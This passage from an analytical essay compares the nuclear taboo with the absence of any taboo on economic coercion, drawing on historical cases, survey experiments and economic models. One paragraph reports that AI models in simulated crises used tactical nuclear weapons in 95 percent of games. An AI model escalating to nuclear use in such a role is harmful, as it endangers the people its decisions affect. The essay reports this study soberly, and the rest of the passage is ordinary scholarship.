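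In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat by a country without nuclear weapons and never came close to using its own. Fear of war with China was one reason, but officials also disliked even discussing nuclear use. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, described to State Department planners hypothetical devices in which a nuclear explosion would propel conventional weapons at the enemy. The planners objected even to a version in which the explosion would occur inside the United States. Cohen concluded that they cared about setting off a nuclear explosive in anger, whatever it did to the target. This is some of Tannenwald's best evidence, because it shows that the planners' objection to nuclear weapons didn't depend on the damage they would do.

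In 1969 President Nixon's staff planned an escalation of the Vietnam War that might have included nuclear strikes on supply routes, and he cancelled it after huge protests that October. Tannenwald concludes that Nixon did not share the taboo but had to take account of people who did. But the protesters opposed the whole war, so the episode is weaker evidence of a restraint specific to nuclear weapons.

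By the Gulf War of 1991, American officials largely took it for granted that they would not use nuclear weapons. President Bush had privately decided not to retaliate with them even if Iraq used chemical weapons. His chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that." The United States was also winning without nuclear weapons. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his memoirs that a study he ordered found it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi division spread across the desert. Tannenwald replies that the United States had such good conventional weapons partly because earlier governments, already reluctant to use nuclear ones, had paid to develop alternatives.

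The taboo may also make other kinds of destruction easier to accept. In the same war, the American-led coalition used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast. It also wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and Tannenwald blames this damage for many civilian deaths from disease and deprivation. She suggests the stigma on nuclear weapons drew attention away from such methods.

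### How the taboo arose

In 1945 most American leaders regarded the atomic bomb as a legitimate weapon, and about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces how this changed.

Truman set the bomb apart early by giving custody of it to a civilian agency instead of the military. In 1948 a UN commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones in a new category, "weapons of mass destruction". The Soviet Union, which had a large army and few bombs, gained from anything that made American nuclear weapons harder to use. In 1950 it backed a petition, signed by 500 million people, to ban nuclear weapons.

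A mass movement against nuclear testing followed an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific in 1954. Tests were scattering radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists were finding radioactive strontium in milk. Scientists, churches, students and housewives joined the campaign, and people came to think of the bomb as a kind of poison as well as a large explosive. By the middle of the decade, most Americans told pollsters that their country should not use nuclear weapons first.

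The American government resisted the taboo. In October 1953 it adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", and Dulles spent years attacking what he called the "false distinction" between them and conventional arms. The army sent thousands of small nuclear weapons to Europe. By 1958 Eisenhower and Dulles had accepted that the campaign had failed, although neither shared the taboo.

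From 1961, countries without nuclear weapons used their majority in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions calling for a ban on use. The United States voted against such resolutions, but it later accepted restrictions under the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-free zone. In 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A treaty banning nuclear weapons entirely came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

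Each crisis that passed without nuclear use also became a precedent. President Johnson treated the record itself as valuable when he said in 1964, "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another."

Tannenwald uses this history to dispute the view that powerful states create the norms that suit them. But the history does not show that weak states and protesters could have succeeded alone, since one superpower was on their side. Tannenwald also thinks luck mattered, and that the taboo might never have formed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

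### Why "none" is easier to agree on than "a few"

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, offered a separate explanation based on how rivals coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) asks how two people can each expect the same outcome when many are possible. They could divide $100 to the nearest cent in 9,999 ways if each must get something. They can expect the same division only if something makes it stand out, as symmetry does for an equal split.

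Enemies at war have a similar problem, because they can seldom negotiate limits and each must guess which ones the other will recognise. Schelling's example was poison gas, which was not used on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. In a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he wrote that "no gas" is "simple and unambiguous", while "some gas" raises questions of how much, where and in what circumstances.

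Suppose two nuclear powers would each tolerate a few small nuclear strikes on a battlefield, but have never discussed it. One thinks "a few" means five, and the other thinks ten. When the sixth weapon explodes, the first believes the limit has been broken and the second doesn't. They might also disagree about how big a small weapon is, or whether a port counts as a battlefield. If the limit is zero, both sides know that the first explosion breaks it.

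Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), used this reasoning to explain why arms controllers opposed even nuclear explosions that seemed useful. Engineers had proposed digging canals with them, and in the 1970s some suggested generating electricity by setting off tiny bombs in underground caverns. Experts dismissed the power scheme without argument. The neutron bomb, which kills with radiation and does comparatively little damage to buildings, raised the same concern. Critics feared that leaders would be tempted to use it, and that its use would blur the line against using larger nuclear weapons.

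The line between nuclear and conventional weapons does not depend on how much damage they do, since by the end of the 1950s the smallest nuclear weapons were less powerful than the largest conventional ones. States can also respect the line without acknowledging it. In the 1960s the Soviet government denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet it spent heavily on aircraft that could drop conventional bombs, an ability that would have been useful only if such a war stayed non-nuclear.

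Tannenwald objects that zero use was not a naturally obvious limit. Dulles promoted a different one, between small battlefield weapons and large ones, and it was American policy for several years. Her point is compatible with Schelling's, since zero use is a stable limit once people see nuclear weapons as a single category, but it took political work to make people see them that way.

### Other explanations

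Deterrence, the fear of being struck in return, is the usual explanation for the non-use of nuclear weapons, and it explains well why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them against each other. Schelling distinguishes this restraint from restraint towards countries that had no nuclear weapons. Deterrence explains less well why the Soviet Union accepted failure in Afghanistan, or why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982.

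In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the 2007 book that grew out of her article, Tannenwald adds that Argentina, Iraq and others attacked nuclear powers or their forces as if they did not expect a nuclear reply. They may have known about the taboo, but Argentina's generals could also have reasoned that, even without a taboo, Britain would not think a few thinly populated islands were worth a nuclear war.

Nuclear weapons may have had little military use in these wars, as Powell's study suggests for Iraq. This explanation is weaker for Vietnam, where ports, bridges and airfields would have made good targets.

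Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, prefers the term "tradition of nonuse". He argues that leaders hold back mainly out of prudence, because they fear setting a precedent that others would follow. A tradition and a taboo should differ only once broken, because a tradition then ends, whereas a taboo such as the one against incest survives many violations. Tannenwald thinks the nuclear norm could survive a violation too, but accepts that it is more fragile than most taboos, because everyone would see the violation and states have few ways to contain its effects.

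### What the public would accept

People who have absorbed a taboo should reject a nuclear strike even when it would work better than the alternatives. Daryl Press, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). They gave Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria and the president could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear weapons. Both options would kill about 1,000 civilians. The researchers varied how likely the conventional strike was to succeed.

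| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Chance that the nuclear strike succeeds | Respondents preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 70% | 90% | 39% |
| 45% | 90% | 51% |

When the nuclear and non-nuclear options were equally good, most people avoided the nuclear one, so they had some aversion to it. But they readily set that aversion aside for a military advantage, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo.

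Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) recreated the 1945 choice between invading Japan and dropping the atomic bomb, but in a hypothetical war with Iran. In the scenario, the United States imposes severe sanctions on Iran, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, and an American invasion stalls. The president can march on Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on Mashhad, its second-largest city.

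About 56 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike to the invasion when the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and 48 percent did when it would kill 2 million. Nearly 60 percent in each group said they would approve if the president ordered it. In another version, about two thirds preferred conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. The gap of roughly ten points between conventional and nuclear bombing suggests that respondents had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons in particular.

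Later studies have mostly found the same weakness. In 2019 Alida Haworth, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a preventive attack on North Korea. Most opposed one, but support for a nuclear strike did not fall significantly when the expected North Korean deaths rose from 15,000 to 1.1 million. Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), found that many people in Britain, France and Israel would also support a nuclear strike if it was likely to work better than a conventional one. In *Still Taboo?* (2021), however, Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that support fell after people read vivid descriptions of what a nuclear strike does.

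These findings weaken one part of Tannenwald's account, in which public opinion restrains leaders who lack scruples of their own. They are weaker evidence about how leaders themselves would act. Reid Pauly, in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), studied declassified records of war games that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against countries that had none, mainly because they feared unpredictable consequences and damage to America's reputation. Their restraint was closer to Sagan's prudence than to moral horror. Survey respondents also answer alone, within minutes, and are told the odds of success, whereas a president would hear from frightened allies and could not trust the odds.

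### Since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. According to Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024), American intelligence agencies that autumn put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50 percent if Russian forces in southern Ukraine faced collapse. The Economist's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* states the pessimistic conclusion in its title. In October 2024 the Nobel committee gave its peace prize to Japanese survivors of the atomic bombings and warned that the taboo was under pressure. A month later Russia widened the circumstances in which its doctrine allows nuclear use. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

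Yet Russia did not use a nuclear weapon when it retreated from the city of Kherson in November 2022, or when Ukrainian troops seized part of its Kursk region in 2024. The G20 countries, including Russia and China, declared in 2022 that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". American officials had also privately threatened severe consequences, so the taboo does not fully explain Russia's restraint. Russia's nuclear threats have probably weakened the norm against threatening nuclear use more than the norm against use itself.

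*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) raises a different doubt, that the taboo may look robust because of "survivorship bias", since the only crises available to study are those that ended without nuclear use. In the paper's simulated crises between AI models, 95 percent of games included some use of tactical nuclear weapons. The models had no cities to lose, so this is poor evidence about governments. The survivorship argument is also overstated, because historians would have survived a limited nuclear strike in Korea and could have studied it. But governments have been seriously tempted to use nuclear weapons only a handful of times in eighty years, so the record is weak evidence that the taboo would hold if a government were desperate.

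Whatever the exact mix of morality and prudence, the nuclear case has five features against which to compare economic coercion:

- A clear line. A single explosion crosses it, whatever the size of the weapon.
- Sudden and visible harm. Hiroshima gave people one event to picture and commemorate, and the physicist Alvin Weinberg compared its fortieth anniversary to a religious holiday.
- A stigmatised category of weapon. People object to nuclear weapons as a class, including those that would do less damage than conventional bombs.
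- A long record of non-use. A leader who used a nuclear weapon now would be ending more than eighty years of restraint.
- Fear of retaliation. This protects nuclear-armed states and their allies best, and gives little protection to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

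## Why has no such taboo formed against economic coercion?

In the 1960s, developing countries used their votes in the UN General Assembly against both nuclear weapons and economic coercion. Their campaigns helped to produce a nuclear taboo, but the main sanctioning states disregard the resolutions against economic coercion.

There are six common explanations for why economic coercion has no such taboo. It has no clear boundary. People disagree about whether it does harm or only withholds a benefit. Its damage is slow, and many people blame it on the target's own government. Governments value it as an alternative to war. The strongest states gain most from it. States use it so constantly that there is no record of restraint to protect. Each explanation can be tested against history. The taboo on chemical weapons is a further test, because it formed around a weapon that states have used many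 times.

### A line that is hard to draw

People can only treat an act as forbidden if they can recognise it, and scholars do not agree on what a sanction is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* quotes Pape's view that an American threat to punish China over human rights is a sanction, while a threat over copyright infringement is part of a trade war. The political scientist David Baldwin rejected this distinction because he saw no clear boundary between political and economic aims. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026), a proposal for an American doctrine of economic pressure, counts any economic measure, including tariffs and export controls, as a sanction if a government uses it to apply political pressure. By that definition, two identical tariffs can differ in kind because of the motives behind them, which no instrument can detect the way seismographs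 detect a nuclear explosion.

Governments take advantage of this. When the Dalai Lama visited Mongolia in November 2002, China closed the border to most people and goods for two days and blamed "technical issues" with the trains. It stopped importing Philippine bananas in 2012 during a territorial dispute. In 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China announced that Taiwanese fruit and seafood were infested with pests. *Just Do It* (2024), a study of Chinese sanctions between 1990 and 2023, found that China did not officially acknowledge 87 percent of them as sanctions.

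The United States announces its sanctions, but it too can gain from leaving unclear how far it will go. Drezner points out in *There Is No Nuclear Sanctions Option* that American officials had to be vague about what they would do if Russia invaded Ukraine. If they had mentioned the Russian central bank's reserves, Russia could have moved the money.

The blurred line helps explain why there is no taboo on economic coercion in general, but not why governments feel free to use its most conspicuous forms. Cutting a bank off from SWIFT and freezing a central bank's reserves are easy to recognise, so taboos should have formed against them if the blurred line were the main obstacle. Yet Western governments cut off Iranian banks in 2012 and froze Russia's reserves in 2022, and they argued much more about whether to confiscate the reserves than about whether to freeze them.

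### Harm or a withheld benefit

People can see what a government has done and still disagree about whether it harmed anyone. Philosophers have studied the same problem in dealings between individuals, mostly in response to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Kiener explains that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Both definitions need a baseline, which Nozick said could be statistical (what would normally happen) or moral (what ought to happen).

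Nozick's example was a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises not to if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the slave. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, which makes this proposal a threat. Critics objected to letting the recipient's preference decide.

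In two hypothetical cases, country A wants country B to close a foreign military base. In the first, A's state mining company, which has never supplied B, will sign a ten-year contract only if the base closes. In the second, unless the base closes, A will disconnect B's hospitals from a clearing house in A that they have used for years to pay for medicine.

| Baseline | Declining the new contract | Cutting off the payment system |
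|---|---|---|
| What normally happens | An offer, since B has no contract now | A threat, since payments normally go through |
| What ought to happen | An offer, unless A owes B the minerals | A threat only if A owes B continued service |

The baselines lead to the same conclusion about the contract but can lead to different conclusions about the payment system. A could argue that B joined voluntarily and that no country has to provide financial services to another forever.

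A cut-off can do more than withdraw a benefit, because those who depend on a system can lose their alternatives to it. Suppose the hospitals could process 600 orders a day on paper before they joined the system and 1,000 afterwards. They then dismissed the clerks who handled the paper orders, so in the first weeks after a cut-off they can process only 200. Losing only the benefit A had provided would reduce their capacity by 400 orders a day, but they lose 800 and are worse off than if they had never joined. After a year they may have rebuilt their paper process and returned to 600, and A's description of the cut-off as a withdrawn benefit becomes more accurate. Whether a cut-off does harm therefore depends partly on how suddenly it comes.

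Alan Wertheimer proposed a stricter test, under which a proposal is coercive only if it is wrongful and the victim is morally entitled to give in to it. The mining contract fails the second condition because B can refuse it and carry on as before. If patients would die without medicine, B is entitled to give in over the payment system, but A can still deny that ending the service is wrongful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that Wertheimer accepted several baselines and thought the right one depended on what was at issue. That is sensible in philosophy, but in diplomacy it lets each government choose the baseline that suits it.

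If disputed baselines are an obstacle, states should agree more readily where something else has fixed the baseline, and they do. The International Court of Justice found that the American embargo on Nicaragua broke a treaty promising trade, but not the general rule against intervention. States also object more widely to secondary sanctions than to primary ones, and another of Kiener's examples suggests why. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that offering someone a badly paid job can be coercive if the employer is also preventing them from finding work elsewhere. Similarly, a state that refuses to trade with B can say that it is only withholding its own trade, but not if it also stops other countries from trading with B.

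Disputes of this kind can be settled. Milanovic compares them to domestic ones over electricity companies that threaten to disconnect poor customers in winter, or landlords who threaten to evict tenants. Legislatures and courts draw somewhat arbitrary lines, and people mostly accept them. No legislature can do this for states, and national courts are reluctant to try. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court considered Ukraine's argument that Russia had used illegitimate pressure to make it borrow money. The judges sent the alleged threats of force to trial but held that economic pressure between states could not amount to duress in English law. They described such measures as "part of the armoury of the state since classical times".

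### Harm that few people see

Sanctions rarely produce an event like Hiroshima. When a child dies because a hospital lacked a spare part for a machine, the death comes months after the decision that contributed to it, and the country's government may also have mismanaged the budget. Sanctioning governments can therefore blame the target government, often with some justification.

Officials also choose their words carefully. Tilahun and Okafor report that officials used to speak of the "collateral damage" of sanctions, a military term, and now prefer "unintended consequences". They also describe evasion in plumbing terms, as a leak to be stopped.

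If sanctions meet little opposition because their harm is hard to see, opposition should grow when the harm becomes visible. Iraq is the best test of this. Reports of mass child deaths caused an outcry in the 1990s, and the Security Council changed its methods, although the most influential estimate of the deaths later proved wrong. Millar and Tilahun regard the move to targeted sanctions as an implicit admission that general embargoes risk violating humanitarian principles. But the reaction did not stop governments from going on to impose sanctions on central banks and whole industries.

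In experiments, people care about civilian suffering when researchers tell them about it, although not enough to suggest a taboo. McLean and Roblyer, in *Public support for economic sanctions*, found that people were less likely to support sanctions that caused the target's population a lot of pain. In a July 2022 survey experiment, researchers showed 2,007 Germans possible packages of sanctions on Russia and asked how much more they would pay for energy each month to support each one. The average answer was just over €30, about a tenth of their energy bills.

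Respondents would pay €4.74 more for a package that expropriated Russian oligarchs. Higher Russian unemployment reduced what they would pay by €0.80 when the oligarchs kept their assets, but increased it by €1.48 when the oligarchs lost them. The difference between these two effects is statistically weak, but it is some evidence against a taboo, since people who thought it wrong in principle to hurt civilians would not pay extra to do so. Unemployment is a mild harm, however, and the experiment can't show how respondents would have reacted to deaths.

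Ordinary polls find broad support for sanctions. An E-International Relations article cites a 2022 poll in which 77 percent of Americans supported sanctions on Russia. The article warns that most surveys ask about costs only after respondents have declared their support, which may make them seem more willing to bear those costs than they are.

These attitudes do not explain the missing taboo well, because similar experiments have found that the public's aversion to nuclear weapons is also weak. If a nuclear taboo can exist despite such opinions, the difference must lie mostly in what officials, activists and diplomats believe, and in what they can organise people to oppose, which is harder when the harm is gradual and has several causes.

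### A substitute for war

Supporters of sanctions usually compare them with war rather than with ordinary trade, so almost any sanction looks moderate. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia and insisted that this was compatible with its neutrality. Tilahun and Okafor interpret this as a sign that sanctioning governments firmly separate sanctions from warfare.

Sanctions are also the main way of punishing states that break other rules. Margaret Doxey, a sanctions scholar cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called them "a kind of fine for international misbehaviour". No international police force can arrest a government, so an effective taboo on economic coercion would leave criticism and military force as almost the only ways to enforce many other norms.

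This explanation implies that the people most likely to campaign against the mistreatment of foreigners should often campaign for sanctions, and the history of apartheid supports this. In 1962, African and Asian countries led the General Assembly in asking all members to boycott South African goods and close their ports to South African ships. In 1970, many of the same governments supported the declaration that condemned the use of economic measures to coerce another state. Activists in Europe and North America spent the next two decades demanding more economic pressure on South Africa. The movement against nuclear weapons did not face this conflict, because hardly any of its members wanted to use nuclear weapons for a good cause.

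Some people have even suggested using sanctions to defend the nuclear taboo. In 2022 the arms control expert Jon Wolfsthal proposed deterring Russia from using a nuclear weapon by threatening it with a severe global economic response. Drezner doubted that this would work without China and India, or against an already desperate leader.

Proposals for new norms also allow coercion for good causes. Chachko and Newman (2025), in *Building norms of economic coercion*, would judge a measure by who decides on it, its purpose and its means. They would presume measures legitimate when several countries adopt them for the common good, and would be suspicious of those that one country adopts for narrow reasons. Such a norm could be useful, but because almost every government believes its own purposes are good, it could not become a taboo like the nuclear one, which condemns first use whatever the purpose.

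The claim that sanctions replace war is only partly true. Baldwin pointed out that a government planning a war may impose sanctions first, to show that it has tried everything else. Many of the sanctions that Hufbauer and colleagues counted as successes also accompanied military force. But this explanation holds as long as governments and voters believe sanctions are an alternative to war.

### The interests of the strongest states

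Economic coercion requires having something that others need, so rich countries can use it most. Bâli's *Weapons Against the Weak* describes sanctions as a tool disproportionately available to the Global North for dictating terms to the Global South. Powerful states also have less reason to fear retaliation. In Lawfare in 2019, Farrell and Newman discussed a proposal for Europe to build up its own coercive power. They noted that the proposal implied the United States overused sanctions partly because it did not have to worry about pushback.

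If interests decide the matter, we would expect governments to change their principles when their power changes, and governments on both sides have done so. Western governments spent decades resisting the idea that economic pressure could be illegal, but started to condemn economic coercion after China began to use its market against their allies. Harlan Cohen (2025) observes in *The International Order, International Law, and the Definition of Security* that the United States and the European Union now interpret the rules on security, coercion and intervention in ways that echo the old arguments of developing countries.

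China still endorses the 1970 declaration, but in 2021 it passed an Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law that closely follows American legislation, according to Mitchell's *Economic Coercion in a Multipolar World*. The law lets officials freeze assets, refuse visas and forbid business with people and organisations they name. China has used it against American arms manufacturers and against the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, which had hosted a meeting with Taiwan's president and probably had little in China to lose. Mitchell adds that China showed no interest in supporting Venezuela's request that the International Criminal Court consider the harm done by American sanctions.

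Power can't be the whole explanation, because the United States also had the most to gain from nuclear weapons when the nuclear taboo began to form. Dulles attacked the taboo for years and failed. Soviet support for the campaign against the bomb can't fully explain the difference either, since the Soviet Union also opposed Western sanctions. An important difference is that sanctions are harder to replace, which is partly why the strongest states resist a taboo on them. American leaders who gave up the idea of using nuclear weapons still had the world's best conventional forces, but a president who gave up economic pressure would often have to choose between diplomatic protest and military force.

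### Constant use

In 1964 President Johnson could point to nineteen years without a nuclear attack, but no leader can point to a similar period without economic coercion. Familiarity also makes a practice seem natural. Mitchell recalls that in 1961 two international lawyers, Myres McDougal and Florentino Feliciano, called economic coercion "inescapable in the ordinary relations of states".

Explaining the lack of a taboo by the constant use of economic coercion risks circularity, because the lack of a taboo is also a reason for that use. The explanation is more informative where states have stopped doing something. The Security Council, for example, no longer imposes general embargoes, and a proposal for one would now need an unusual justification, which fits the idea that abstention strengthens a norm. But the Council stopped because its members had come to think such embargoes were wrong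 or counterproductive, so abstention reinforced a change of opinion that had already begun.

### What chemical weapons show

Chemical weapons are a useful comparison because the taboo against them is strong even though it has been broken repeatedly. The table shows how well each explanation fits their case.

| Explanation for the missing economic taboo | Do chemical weapons differ in this respect? | Does the explanation survive? |
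|---|---|---|
| No clear line | Yes, though tear gas and industrial chemicals blur the line | Mostly |
| Disputed baseline | Yes, gassing people harms them on any baseline | Yes |
| Slow harm, easily blamed on others | Yes, though users often blame their enemies | Mostly |
| Valued for preventing war and enforcing norms | Yes, few people ever wanted gas for these purposes | Yes |
| Strongest states gain most | Only partly, since they had the largest stocks but could do without them | Partly |
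| Constant use | Only partly, since use was repeated but exceptional | In a weaker form |

The comparison with chemical weapons suggests most clearly that a taboo can survive violations. The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* reports that states or other groups have used these weapons in almost every decade since their invention. In *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013), the political scientist Richard Price argues that a norm can remain valid after a violation, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. After a chemical attack in Syria killed about 1,400 people in August 2013, both sides in the civil war denied responsibility. Within weeks, Syria agreed to join the treaty banning chemical weapons and give up its stocks. In Price's view, the attack unexpectedly strengthened the taboo.

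Syria later used chemical weapons again, so Price was too optimistic about the effect on Syria's government. But *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, published by E-International Relations, reports that many commentators thought the norm had survived, although Western powers had not carried out the military strikes they discussed in 2013. Other governments did not conclude that gas had become acceptable.

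The amount of harm does not explain the taboo against gas either. About 100,000 people had died in Syria from bullets, bombs and shells before the gas attack, yet Price notes that no country had been seriously considering intervention. He does not think that dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons. When states agreed in 1925 to ban the use of gas in war, they feared that aircraft would drop it on cities and kill on a vast scale, but the stigma outlasted that fear. By the same logic, proof that sanctions kill hundreds of thousands of people a year would not automatically create a taboo against them, and a taboo could form without such proof.

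The taboo against chemical weapons formed despite inconsistent enforcement. For decades, governments largely tolerated gas attacks outside what they called the civilised world, and they paid little attention when Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s. Even so, a treaty banning possession of the weapons followed in 1993. Western double standards about sanctions therefore do not by themselves rule out a norm against economic coercion, although they give critics an easy reply.

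Supporters of gas also had a humanitarian argument. After the First World War, American officers pointed out that soldiers wounded by gas were less likely to die than soldiers wounded by other weapons. The argument failed, but that may be a poor guide to how the similar case for sanctions will fare. Armies that gave up gas had plenty of other weapons, and nobody relied on gas to uphold international law. Governments do rely on sanctions for that, including to uphold the ban on gas. A 1991 American law requires sanctions on states that use chemical weapons, and the United States applied it to Russia after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England.

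Constant use still matters in a weaker sense, because it can make a practice seem normal. Price told BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* that people never got used to pictures of civilians choking on gas as they did to pictures of civilians killed by bombing from the air. Between the world wars, many people feared both. Air forces then bombed cities so often that it came to seem a normal part of war, while gas remained unusual enough to shock. Economic coercion, like bombing, is used so often that it seems normal.

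### Accusations and denials

Price's argument can also support an objection to the question itself. If denial and condemnation are signs of a norm, a weak norm against economic coercion may already exist, because governments often deny practising it and accuse their rivals of it.

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies noted a "disturbing rise in incidents of economic coercion" and called on all countries to refrain from it. In June the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand made a joint declaration against trade-related coercion. An EU regulation meant to protect member states from economic coercion came into force in December. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry condemned new American restrictions on chip exports in nearly the same terms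 on 17 November 2026. China itself had required licences for exports of important rare earths since April 2025.

The wording of the Western statements suggests that the governments issuing them did not want to bind themselves. Cogan (2024) points out in *Two Approaches to Economic Coercion* that the statements did not name China and avoided saying whether economic coercion was legal. They implied that Chinese measures were improper and American ones acceptable, without stating a rule that separated the two. They also hid a disagreement between the EU and the United States. The EU defines economic coercion more broadly, and its definition may cover American measures as well as Chinese ones.

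China's denials are better evidence of a norm, but they may have another explanation. Some scholars think China conceals its sanctions to preserve its image as a peaceful power and a victim of foreign bullying. *Just Do It* argues instead that concealment makes it harder for the target to bring a case at the World Trade Organization and retaliate legally. A visit by the Dalai Lama does not plausibly threaten China's security, so China could not rely on the WTO's security exception and denied that it had closed the Mongolian border because of the visit. American arms sales to Taiwan fit the exception much better, and China openly threatened sanctions on the companies involved.

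This pattern suggests that China was worried about legal consequences, though it may also have been concerned about its image. A government might also admit to a sanction when it thinks others will find it justified. Either way, the denials show that rules can affect how a state coerces others without stopping the coercion. China has become more open about its sanctions since 2021, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a norm were gaining strength.

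The contrast with chemical weapons is clearest in the American case. The US Treasury publishes the names of the people and companies it sanctions and takes credit for the damage. No government that used gas in recent decades has done anything comparable. American officials accept the description of what they did but object to calling it coercion.

The accusations are therefore useful mostly as rhetoric, but they would be useless if nobody cared about coercion. They show that governments expect one another to give a reason for economic pressure, such as national security or an earlier wrong by the target. This weak norm makes unexplained bullying of a small country slightly more embarrassing, but it restrains little because a government can nearly always find a reason.

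### Which explanations carry the most weight?

Probably the main reason no taboo has formed is that sanctions are useful for enforcing other rules. This explains why governments accept even easily recognised forms of economic coercion, and why the anti-apartheid movement demanded sanctions when it might have been expected to oppose economic coercion. The next most important reason is the disputed baseline, which lets a government admit that it cut a country off and still deny that it did any harm.

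A general taboo is less likely mainly because the blurred line makes violations hard to identify and the slowness of the harm makes opposition hard to organise. The interests of powerful states explain who resists new rules and why China and the West have exchanged arguments. But such resistance doesn't always prevent a taboo. Powerful states also resisted the nuclear taboo, and the United States took fifty years to ratify the 1925 ban on using gas. The constant use of economic coercion is more a result of the missing taboo than its cause, though it helps to keep one from forming.

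This ranking is uncertain because it rests on comparisons with only two taboos, both concerning weapons of war. Economic coercion also faces all six obstacles at once, so nobody can observe the effect of removing one.

The general UN embargo comes closest to such an experiment. It was easy to recognise, and its harm had been visible in Iraq. Diplomats had also developed targeted sanctions that could replace it, much as conventional arms had replaced nuclear weapons and gas. Once the Security Council had this alternative, it gave up general embargoes. Governments have not found a similar replacement for economic pressure as a whole.

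## What restrains states without a taboo?

Governments use less economic coercion than they could. The United States has not cut China's largest banks off from the dollar, and China has never stopped exporting rare earths to every buyer at once. They hold back mostly because they fear that customers will leave, rivals will retaliate, or companies and voters at home will object.

### Driving customers away

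When a state uses a hub as a weapon, everyone who depends on the hub has a reason to look for another. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton and colleagues model where this could lead. Governments first decide how far to let their banks rely on a dominant state's payment system and how much to support a domestic one. The dominant state then tells each bank to meet a demand or lose access.

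The dominant state demands as much as a cut-off would cost the bank, so the bank keeps only what it could have earned without access, however good the foreign system is. A government that foresees this cares only about raising what its banks could earn without access. Because of network effects, the domestic system gets weaker when business goes through the foreign one, so in the simplest version of the model, the government's best policy is to ban the foreign system outright.

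Suppose a bank earns 100 using the global system. Without that system, the bank would earn 60 if its country had built up a domestic system, and 40 if everyone had neglected the domestic system.

| Situation | Bank earns | Dominant state takes | Bank keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries use the global system and the dominant state takes all it can | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Countries leave in advance | 60 | 0 | 60 |
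| Countries use the global system and the dominant state takes only a tenth | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Countries would rather keep 60 than 40, so they leave, and the dominant state gets nothing. Each departure also makes the shared system less useful to those that remain, which may push them out too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". In their basic model, every country would be better off if no state could coerce the others.

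A dominant state that could promise to take only a tenth would do better than one that takes all it can. In the example, countries would stay for any share below 40 percent. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant state can gain from international rules even if the rules bind nobody else. They interpret the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund partly this way, and suggest that a weaker commitment to such rules helps explain the recent surge in economic threats.

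Once the domestic systems have declined, the dominant state will be tempted to break its promise and take 60. The model assumes that it keeps its word, but a real government would need some way to convince others that it would.

The result also depends on assuming that there is only one dominant state, that it makes take-it-or-leave-it demands, and that nobody can retaliate. The model further assumes that other governments predict the dominant state's behaviour correctly and can't change their policies afterwards. In the basic version, each country's domestic system is useless to its neighbours, so countries cannot build an alternative together. Clayton and colleagues regard complete separation as an extreme case and expect only a tendency towards it in practice.

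### The dollar since 2022

The freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022 was a good test of this theory, since it showed every central bank that its dollars could become unusable. Yet Fishman (2026) reports in *How to Fight an Economic War* that the dollar's share of international payments rose over the next three years, at the expense of the euro, the pound and the yen. Fishman, who studies sanctions at the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that switching to those currencies offered no protection because their governments had joined the freeze.

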